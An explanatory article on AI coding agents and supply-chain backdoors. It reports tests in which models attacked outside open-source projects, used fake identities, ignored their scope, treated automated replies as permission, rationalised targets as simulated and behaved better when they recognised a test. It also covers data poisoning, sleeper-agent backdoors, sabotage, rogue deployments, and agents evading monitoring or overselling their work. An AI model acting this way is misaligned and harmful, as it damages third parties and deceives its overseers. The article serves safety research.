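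A lack of ability doesn't explain these errors well. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, and all the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The model also gave this answer more often as its attack went on. Yet the researchers had another AI assess what Mythos 5 had seen during the attack, and in 18 of 25 runs it judged that the new evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence pointed towards a link in only one run.

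The researchers suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Their evidence is indirect because they have no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. They also relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which may not show what drives the models' behaviour.

The models often didn't consider the harm at all. In the replays of the incident, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

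Motivated reasoning could also hide an attack from the company running the agent. Companies use monitoring software to check what an agent does and writes for signs of bad behaviour. If the agent has written that its target is a harmless part of an exercise, the monitor may not flag the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic analysis of a different incident, which concluded that the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

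### Eight models in 100 simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. Each scenario gave the model a security challenge, a list of permitted targets and a summary of attempts that had already failed. Another AI again simulated the network and the internet. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

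| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
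| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate doesn't always mean a model is safe. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably an underestimate, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

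The table is better for comparing models than for estimating how often agents attack projects in everyday use. The company filters were off, and the AI that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which kinds of situation tend to provoke this behaviour.

The researchers conclude that the July attack was an example of a broader problem. They also cite incidents in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real targets.

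### What if the model suspects a test?

A model may detect that its surroundings are simulated, which can distort the results in either direction. It may do things to a maintainer it believes is fake that it wouldn't do to a real person, and so look worse than it is, or it may behave better than usual because it infers that testers are watching.

GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model said, correctly, that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol said this in 24% of its runs, and each of the other models did in fewer than 10%. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. This is less of a concern for Mythos 5's 60% rate, since Mythos 5 rarely said the results were fabricated.

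But a model's belief that nothing is real isn't very reassuring, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way in July and was wrong. OpenAI has found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, models doing real work reasoned that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its environment is simulated. This seems right, because an agent willing to attack whatever it considers fake is safe only if it can reliably tell what is real.

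Newer Anthropic models raise the opposite concern, that they may behave well because they recognise a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of its runs. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less.

### Why did newer models attack less?

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day that UK AISI released its study. The two had shared findings but wrote separate analyses. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

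Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues read some of the records by hand and thought that recognising the test might partly explain Opus 5.5's good behaviour.

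Both explanations could be true. Training may have improved the models, and test awareness may have made the improvement look bigger than it was. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audits, which looked inside the models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test. This awareness affected a substantive choice in 32% of audit records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2.

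cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. That estimate would help to settle the dispute. If the newer models also left outsiders alone in runs where they showed no sign of suspecting a test, better training would be the more likely explanation.

The newer models' apparent improvement also depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of its runs in the 100 scenarios. But when Järviniemi and colleagues placed it partway through the attack in the original incident, it often continued. XenoSpectrum likewise reports that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

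eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes simulations by Anthropic in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high for an agent that works unsupervised.

Outside checks are especially useful when a company and a government tester explain the same result differently. UK AISI has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the July records. Anthropic signed a separate agreement with METR covering its own incidents. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests of its models after these events. The pause is understandable given what went wrong, but it leaves fewer independent results to compare with the company's own.

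### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

UK AISI had already used the simulated scenarios to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that the model tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The results were almost the same in the later study of eight models. Some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

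Astra's attacks went beyond what Mythos 5 had done in July. In some runs, Astra submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one, a very short version of Jia Tan's method. It also used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified the danger. Maintainers would find such an agent harder to refuse than a newcomer whose first contribution is malicious.

The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Astra often considered whether the attack was allowed, and sometimes went ahead even after concluding that the target was out of scope. Its justifications included that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that there was no other way left.

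Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of these runs. Each time, it got the same automatic reply to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

Asking is a good habit, and a person reading the question could simply have refused. But it doesn't help if nobody reads the question.

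When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A line like this is worth including for any agent doing security work, but the four remaining attacks show that instructions alone aren't enough.

OpenAI reports a more favourable overall result, with Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. This doesn't necessarily contradict UK AISI's result, because a model can break fewer rules in general and still do worse in one difficult situation. UK AISI designed its scenarios around such a situation because agents had already caused real incidents there. It also ran its tests with OpenAI's company filters off, and Souly and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

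Even so, Astra's results are worrying because the model is so capable. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Practical obstacles did the most to hold back GPT-5.5, and they will stop fewer attacks as models improve.

### When a person directs the attack

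In all these tests, the agents attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to. People can also send agents to attack other people's repositories, as happened with an agent called hackerbot-claw in early 2026. A maintainer might not be able to tell from the pull request whether the operator intended the attack, but the remedies are different. Clear instructions and better training can prevent an attack that the operator never wanted. A hostile operator will give hostile instructions, so it matters more whether the model refuses, the company's filters work, and the project reviews changes carefully.

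UK AISI's tests give a rough idea of what an agent might attempt without those filters. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own machines doesn't have to use any filters. The tests may understate the danger, because nobody was helping the agents to attack outsiders. A person could choose a suitable project, correct the agent's mistakes and keep an identity active for months. Mythos 5 chose an irrelevant project and gave itself away within days. A competent human partner might have prevented both errors.

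### Has an agent's malicious code reached users?

The project never accepted the code from the July attack, so no users received a backdoor. UK AISI found no real-world harm from the attack and, in August, saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

Mythos 5 went further in an earlier incident, uploading a malicious package to the Python registry PyPI during a different capture-the-flag challenge, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic rated the two incidents as similarly serious, although the agent in the July case had tried permitted methods first. An agent can publish a new package on PyPI without a maintainer's approval, so there was no equivalent of the refusal that stopped the GitHub attack.

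That package may have run on somebody's computer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The PyPI upload was probably one of them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports that models sometimes compromised outside systems during tests.

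A new package is still much less dangerous than a backdoor in established software, because it reaches only the people or programs that choose to install it. To do as much harm as the xz backdoor could have, an agent would have to get malicious code into a project that people already trust, as Mythos 5 tried to do in July, and the code would have to go unnoticed until the next release.

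## Could a tampered or careless model put backdoors into the code it is asked to write?

Mythos 5's attack in July failed partly because the pull request came from an unknown account. A model that a project's own developers use could get a backdoor merged much more easily, because they asked for its code and expect to merge it. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, gave the classic warning about trusted tools. His *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that adds a backdoor to a program, with no sign of it in the source code of either the program or the compiler.

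### Thompson's compiler

Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed. But the compiler was written in C, the same language it translated, so each version was used to build the next. Thompson's second change made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes back. After building that version once, he could delete the changes from the source, and every compiler built from the clean source would still add the backdoor.

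Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect people from code they can't trust. According to *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on the lecture, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack internally. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. If that's right, someone exposed this backdoor by following up a small oddity, as happened with xz and SolarWinds.

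A coding model is like Thompson's compiler in that its users can't inspect it properly. It consists of billions of numbers set by training, and reading the training program wouldn't show whether some of the data had taught the model to write a flaw in certain situations. Developers also train later models on data that includes AI-written code, which is loosely like a compiler building its own successor.

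The comparison is weaker in what the tool produces. Thompson's compiler produced machine code, which hardly anyone reads, while a coding model produces source code that a reviewer can read before merging. His compiler also passed its changes on perfectly to each new version of itself. A new model learns from a huge amount of material besides the old model's output, so a flaw in the old one may not survive.

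Compilers are easier to check than models. One countermeasure, mentioned in a note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, is to rebuild the compiler with the help of a second, independent one and compare the results. But two untampered models asked for the same feature will write different code, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that either one has been tampered with.

### Poisoned training data

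Developers train models on public text, and an attacker may be able to add to that text, which is called data poisoning. The attacker usually wants to plant a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until it sees a certain phrase or situation. Researchers also call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, though it doesn't by itself give anyone access to a computer.

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on much more text. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers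 that training adjusts). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

The poisoned examples taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In smaller experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and taught models that had already had safety training to answer harmful requests. In these experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

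Gibberish is simple for a model to learn and doesn't have to fit what the user is doing, but a useful code backdoor would have to work inside an unfamiliar program and look innocent to a reviewer. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a trigger planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, though in one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Their largest model is also small by current standards. Still, the study shows that developers can't rely on the size of their training data to dilute the poison.

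An older experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), dealt with code directly. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave another. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and it was more likely to persist in larger models. But the researchers had full control of the training and added the behaviour at a later stage, instead of slipping documents into the original data. So neither experiment showed that a few documents slipped into the original data can make a model write exploitable code on cue.

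Anthropic reported later in 2024 that a simple classifier could nearly always detect from these models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. That was encouraging, although the researchers already knew the bad behaviour was present. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still expected behaviours planted by deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", as quoted by NDTV. By April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected progress on two methods to soon make it harder for a poisoned model to reach users. One compares the internals of two models, and the other traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Defenders also have the advantage of moving second, because the attacker has to finalise the poisoned documents before anyone inspects the data or tests the model.

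So far the evidence comes from experiments. None of these studies or company reports describes a commercial coding model that wrote backdoors because an outsider had poisoned its training. That is only moderately reassuring, because a well-made trigger would be hard to notice.

### Sabotage by the model

A model might also work against its user without outside tampering, because training gave it aims that nobody intended. AI companies call this sabotage risk. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 considers eight ways it could lead to catastrophe, which METR (2026) lists in its outside review. In one, a model plants backdoors in code to help future models whose aims also differ from their developers'.

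METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it found several parts of Anthropic's argument weak. It worried mainly that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that these tests had missed.

METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about most kinds of harm, but it is little evidence about backdoors. The xz backdoor was public for over a month before anyone identified it, and the SolarWinds backdoor was public for about nine months.

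Anthropic has since raised its risk estimates. In April 2026, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to an article on Webull, partly because of what had emerged about models' conduct in hacking tests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

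METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An agent that could do this unnoticed would have more chances to tamper with code, though starting a rogue deployment is not the same as planting a backdoor.

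Most of the serious misbehaviour that companies and testers have reported comes from models trying too hard to finish a task, as in the attacks on outside projects. Planting a backdoor to benefit a future model would instead require a lasting hidden goal. Anthropic doesn't believe Mythos Preview has coherent hidden goals, but it can't rule out misaligned actions in rare circumstances.

There is some evidence of milder dishonesty in everyday work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their work with coding agents. It cites an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of these sessions and oversold their success in 1.8%. Neither amounts to sabotage, but a developer who gets a misleading summary has less reason to check the code closely.

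### Ordinary carelessness

Careless code is by far the best documented of these problems, both in tests and in real projects. An attacker who finds an accidental vulnerability can often do the same damage with it as with a deliberate backdoor.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. Automated attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked. In a similar test of coding agents on real repositories, most working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. These figures don't show whether human programmers would have done better.

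Studies also disagree on whether newer models write safer code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better than others. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work in which newer models produced fewer vulnerabilities, but still some.

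Three studies have a human baseline, and their results disagree. Baumann and colleagues used an automated scanner to count new security problems in each commit. It found 0.47 per 1,000 lines when an agent wrote practically all the code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the work, and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

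The real gap may be smaller than those rates suggest. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the human rate, so commits written entirely by agents can have made up only a few percent of the added lines, even though they came from 41% of sessions. That means human-only commits must have been very large on average. If some of them included copied or automatically generated files, people would look more careful per line than they are. People may also have given agents different kinds of work.

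*Not All Agents Are Equal* suggests the opposite. Its scan found at least one warning sign in 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of human ones. The figure for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was far larger, leaving more room for mistakes. The study covers older agents, mainly Codex.

Whether AI code is less secure than human code may depend on the programming language. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human and AI versions of 787,562 functions, with both versions of each function written from the same description. The AI versions had more security problems, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, people made more of the severe memory mistakes. Most of the AI code came from older models. Improta and colleagues also tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8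 on 600 tasks they had picked for being especially prone to security problems, and a scanner found such problems in about a third of them.

All three studies rely mainly on scanners, which flag suspicious patterns but can't confirm that an attacker could exploit them. Together, the studies suggest that agents aren't consistently worse than people at writing secure code, but that code is riskier when only an agent works on it.

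### Copying old mistakes

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested five current models to see whether agents copy vulnerabilities already in a project. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a memory vulnerability, removed the code, and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. Each project came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure. The researchers then ran the new code on an input known to trigger the original vulnerability.

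The agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 91% to 42%. In a separate test with web applications, insecure but unrelated applications in the same repository lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 points.

When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. But agents rarely mentioned flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of the cases where it wrote vulnerable code, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. The models that attacked outsiders in UK AISI's tests showed a similar gap between what they could recognise and what they did. The cause here is probably more mundane, because the agents usually explained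 that they were following the project's existing code.

Twenty pairs is a small sample, and no people took the test. A human newcomer who copies a project's style would probably copy some of its mistakes. But an agent can copy mistakes much faster and in many more places, and each new copy gives the next agent another bad example. Sun and colleagues note that an adversary could start this cycle on purpose, although they didn't test that.

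A general security reminder in the prompt helped every agent but didn't solve the problem. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones. Fixing old vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work therefore seems worthwhile, and it benefits human contributors too.

### A few models in many repositories

One faulty model could affect a large part of the world's new software, far more than the handful of projects a careless programmer affects. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, in which 68% used coding agents every day at work and Claude Code was the most widely adopted. Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code.

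The exact degree of concentration is hard to measure because the public counts cover agents, and one agent can run different models. Sun and colleagues, for example, ran GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, inside Claude Code. The market also changes quickly. Codex led the public counts in mid-2025, and Claude Code led them by late 2026. Developers can evidently switch suppliers, but at any one time a few companies supply most of the models.

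A fault in one of these models would in some ways resemble the SolarWinds update. It would come from a vendor that customers trust, reach many of them at once, and sit inside a product they can't inspect. Cleaning up could be even harder. SolarWinds' customers could check whether they had installed one of three affected versions. Even if a company withdrew a faulty model within hours, the model's code would still be in customers' repositories. Many agents leave no trace in a project's history, so maintainers wouldn't know which commits to check. The flaw might also look different in each project.

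Having many users makes a common fault easier to discover, because thousands of people could run into it, but it helps much less in finding a hidden trigger that almost nobody sets off.

This comparison is still hypothetical for backdoors, but it is already partly real for carelessness. Changing supplier may not help much with carelessness, since all five models that Sun and colleagues tested copied insecure code.

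### Does visible review make models safer than SolarWinds' builds?

A model's code normally goes through a pull request, where people can read it, whereas the SolarWinds intruders bypassed review by changing the code during the build. This difference is the main reason a faulty coding model is less frightening than Thompson's compiler.

But someone has to read the code. Most agent pull requests in the available samples had no formal human review. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the share with such a review ranged from 5.4% for Codex to 51.2% for Copilot. Some developers will have read the code without leaving a record. However, *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research suggesting that developers trust generated code too much, skip careful review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

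However, Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted or pushed back on about half of the agent's turns, even when the agent was writing all the code. These interventions probably catch broken features more often than security holes, because a program with a security hole usually runs normally.

A missing check or a stray character like the one in xz is also much easier for reviewers to overlook than a password written into the code. A reviewer who does find a missing check can't easily tell whether the model was careless, poisoned or working against its user. The way to fix it is the same in all three cases, but if the model was poisoned, everything else it wrote needs reviewing too.

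The reply's strongest point is that a flaw a model writes into code stays in the repository even if a reviewer misses it, unlike SUNSPOT's changes, so anyone with better tools or more time can still find it.

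## How well can agents detect a planted backdoor?

AI agents have become very good at finding accidental flaws in code. There is much less evidence that they can find a deliberately hidden backdoor, and the tests so far are small.

Planted backdoors are harder to detect than accidental vulnerabilities partly because they are harder to confirm. An agent that suspects an accidental vulnerability can often write an input that triggers it and see whether the program crashes or leaks data. A backdoor may do nothing until the right person uses it. The xz backdoor accepted commands only from someone with the attacker's private key, so an agent without that key could not have confirmed its suspicion by trying to break in. Attackers also try to make backdoors look innocent.

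When an attacker makes a backdoor look like a common programming mistake, a tool that finds bugs may find it too, and the project can fix it without knowing it was deliberate. Better bug-finding therefore makes this kind of backdoor harder to keep in the code, though it probably wouldn't have helped much with xz or SolarWinds.

### Accidental flaws

From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), a study of the results, calls it the largest competition to date for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. For the final, DARPA put 70 new flaws into 54 million lines of real open-source code. The finalists found 54 of them (77%) and fixed 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA has also published higher rates, 86% found and 68% fixed, which match 54 and 43 out of 63 flaws, so it may have used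 a different total.

The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Maintainers found and fixed one at about the same time, as ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* notes. Each successful task, such as finding or fixing a flaw, cost about $152 on average. But DARPA planted its flaws for the competitors to find, so the results are weak evidence of how such systems would do against an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

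Models have improved a lot since that final. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Google has a bug-finding agent called Big Sleep, and its Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover vulnerabilities and how fast attackers exploit them.

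The biggest numbers come from Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models to search their own software for vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic based its figures on a survey of some of its partners and considers them an undercount, but outsiders have little way to check them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

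Anthropic's own search of open-source projects is easier to assess. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible vulnerabilities as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by reproducing each problem and judging whether it was real, and had confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers probably won't fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The process also prioritizes the most serious findings, so the rate could be different for the remaining findings, which number more than 31,000.

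*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a smaller check with a similar result. Professional testers reviewed 97 findings that an early version of Anthropic's scanner had rated serious. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known or duplicates, and one wrong. The same service did much worse on curl, where it mostly reported ordinary bugs. Much of the gap may be because the testers reviewed only findings rated serious, and because people had already searched curl unusually thoroughly.

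Patrick Garrity is more sceptical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by the security company VulnCheck. He counts 442 published vulnerabilities that he can credit to Anthropic, and finds that attackers have exploited only two. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because the point of finding them is to fix them before anyone exploits them. His complaint that few have been fixed is better supported. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers by November and knew of 629 fixes, while Garrity found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

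Still, agents find real flaws in large numbers, and people can confirm them. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that AI reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier but are now as good as human ones, or better. He particularly likes reports that include a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away. A report that somebody seems to be hiding something in the code is much harder to verify.

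### Backdoors in compiled programs

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, the software company Quesma tested how well agents find deliberate backdoors (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added backdoors to open-source programs, including web servers and a program for remote logins, then compiled the programs and removed the labels that would have made them easier to read. The agents got no source code, only the compiled program and standard tools for taking programs apart. In most tasks, they had to decide whether there was a backdoor and, if so, point to its exact location.

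This resembles what SolarWinds customers would have faced, because they had only the finished product. It is also relevant to xz, where the attacker hid compiled code inside test files.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors, the best result in the original test. Grabowski and colleagues think a skilled person could have spotted these backdoors without much trouble. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time.

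Some models raised far fewer false alarms than others. In the later rankings, published in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% of the backdoors but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms.

That 0% is encouraging, but it comes from a benchmark of only 33 tasks, and only some of them involve clean programs. Even if a model had judged 33 different clean programs correctly, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run the model on about 30,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

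In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It first searched the program for suspicious words and found nothing. Then it noticed that one of the server's libraries could run system commands, identified the function responsible, and read it. Before reporting the backdoor, it checked that the main program used that function.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function in dnsmasq, a program that gives devices their network addresses, and identified that it ran a system command. dnsmasq has a legitimate feature that also runs commands, so the model treated the function as part of that feature and moved on. The command came from a message sent by another machine on the network, but the model never checked its source. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and described in detail how an ordinary setting in one of the servers was a backdoor,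 citing behaviour that wasn't in the program.

Grabowski and colleagues blame a lack of strategy for many of the failures. A program can have thousands of functions, and the backdoor may take up a dozen lines. A person would start with the parts that handle messages from outside, but the agents often read functions at random or spent all their effort on harmless libraries. Poor tools can also limit agents. The researchers left out programs written in Go because the free tools couldn't handle them properly.

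The best result in Quesma's rankings rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. More capable models have come out since, and they would very likely do better. Agents may also do better on pull requests than on compiled programs, since source code is much easier to read. On the other hand, an attacker who opens a pull request expects somebody to read it, and Quesma's researchers made little effort to disguise their backdoors.

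### Screening new packages

A registry such as npm could have an AI model check each new version of a package before anyone installs it. Many malicious packages would be easier to catch than the xz backdoor because they act immediately. The altered Nx packages, for instance, stole passwords and stayed on npm for hours, so a reliable scan that took a few minutes would have protected most of the victims.

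*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a similar trial at VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware. VirusTotal's AI analysed 9,981 new programs for Apple devices, all from one day in October 2025, using only the programs themselves. It found several pieces of malware that no antivirus product had detected, including one that steals information from Macs. It also helped to identify 30 harmless files that antivirus products had wrongly flagged, and the makers of those products then corrected the errors.

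AI can cause false alarms, but it can also reduce them by giving a second opinion on files that another tool has flagged. However, malware is probably much more common among the files people send to VirusTotal than among package updates, so a package registry would get more false alarms for each real find.

Unlike VirusTotal's AI, a registry can also compare a new version of a package with the previous version and with the source code it supposedly came from. Comparing the package with its source would have exposed the malicious code in the event-stream attack. An AI model could check whether each difference has an ordinary explanation, such as an automatically generated file. It would have more trouble with a backdoor that a maintainer had merged months earlier, because the package would match its source.

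### What would a detector have needed to see?

A detector can find a backdoor only if the data it examines contains evidence of it, however good the model is. The table shows what each kind of data would have revealed about the two attacks before anyone discovered them.

| What the detector examines | xz | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and pull requests | Unexplained test files, but not the script that activated them | Nothing, because the intruders didn't change the repository |
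| The release compared with its source | An altered build script in the archive | Extra code in the product, after a clean rebuild |
| The build machine | A build script extracting code from a test file | A hidden program replacing a source file |
| The running program | Slow logins and memory errors | Orion contacting an unfamiliar system |
| The contributor's conduct | Pressure from unknown accounts and changes to bug-testing settings | Nothing, because the intruders weren't contributors |

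Most projects would use an agent to review pull requests, and an agent in that role would have been in a poor position to detect either backdoor. With xz, it might sensibly have asked Jia Tan how the new test files were made, but Jia Tan was good at inventing harmless answers.

The release archive would have been a much better place to look. Comparing an archive with its repository lists any malicious change alongside all the automatically generated files, and people soon stop reading such lists. An agent could check whether the usual tools would have produced each difference, which may be the most useful job it could have done for xz. A maintainer could rule out a false alarm in minutes by generating the file again and seeing whether it matched.

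The build machine held the clearest evidence of the SolarWinds attack. CrowdStrike argues that its own software could have detected the attack there. The company ran a machine-learning model it had shipped in September 2019 on SUNSPOT's main file, which the attackers apparently created about five months later. The model flagged the file with high confidence.

This was a vendor's test of its own product on one file it already knew was malicious. Nobody can judge how useful the alarm would have been without knowing how many harmless files the model flags. The intruders had also been inside SolarWinds for months and might have changed the file if they had known such a scanner was running. CrowdStrike itself warns against relying only on this kind of file analysis to detect such a sophisticated attack.

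Both attacks caused signs of trouble in running programs, but someone had to find the cause. Andres Freund found it for xz. For SolarWinds, the Justice Department's investigation failed to find it, and FireEye later needed a large team of specialists. Agents could make these investigations much less work, so people could follow up more small oddities. This seems a better use of agents than scanning everything, because an investigator who already has a strange symptom can tolerate more false leads.

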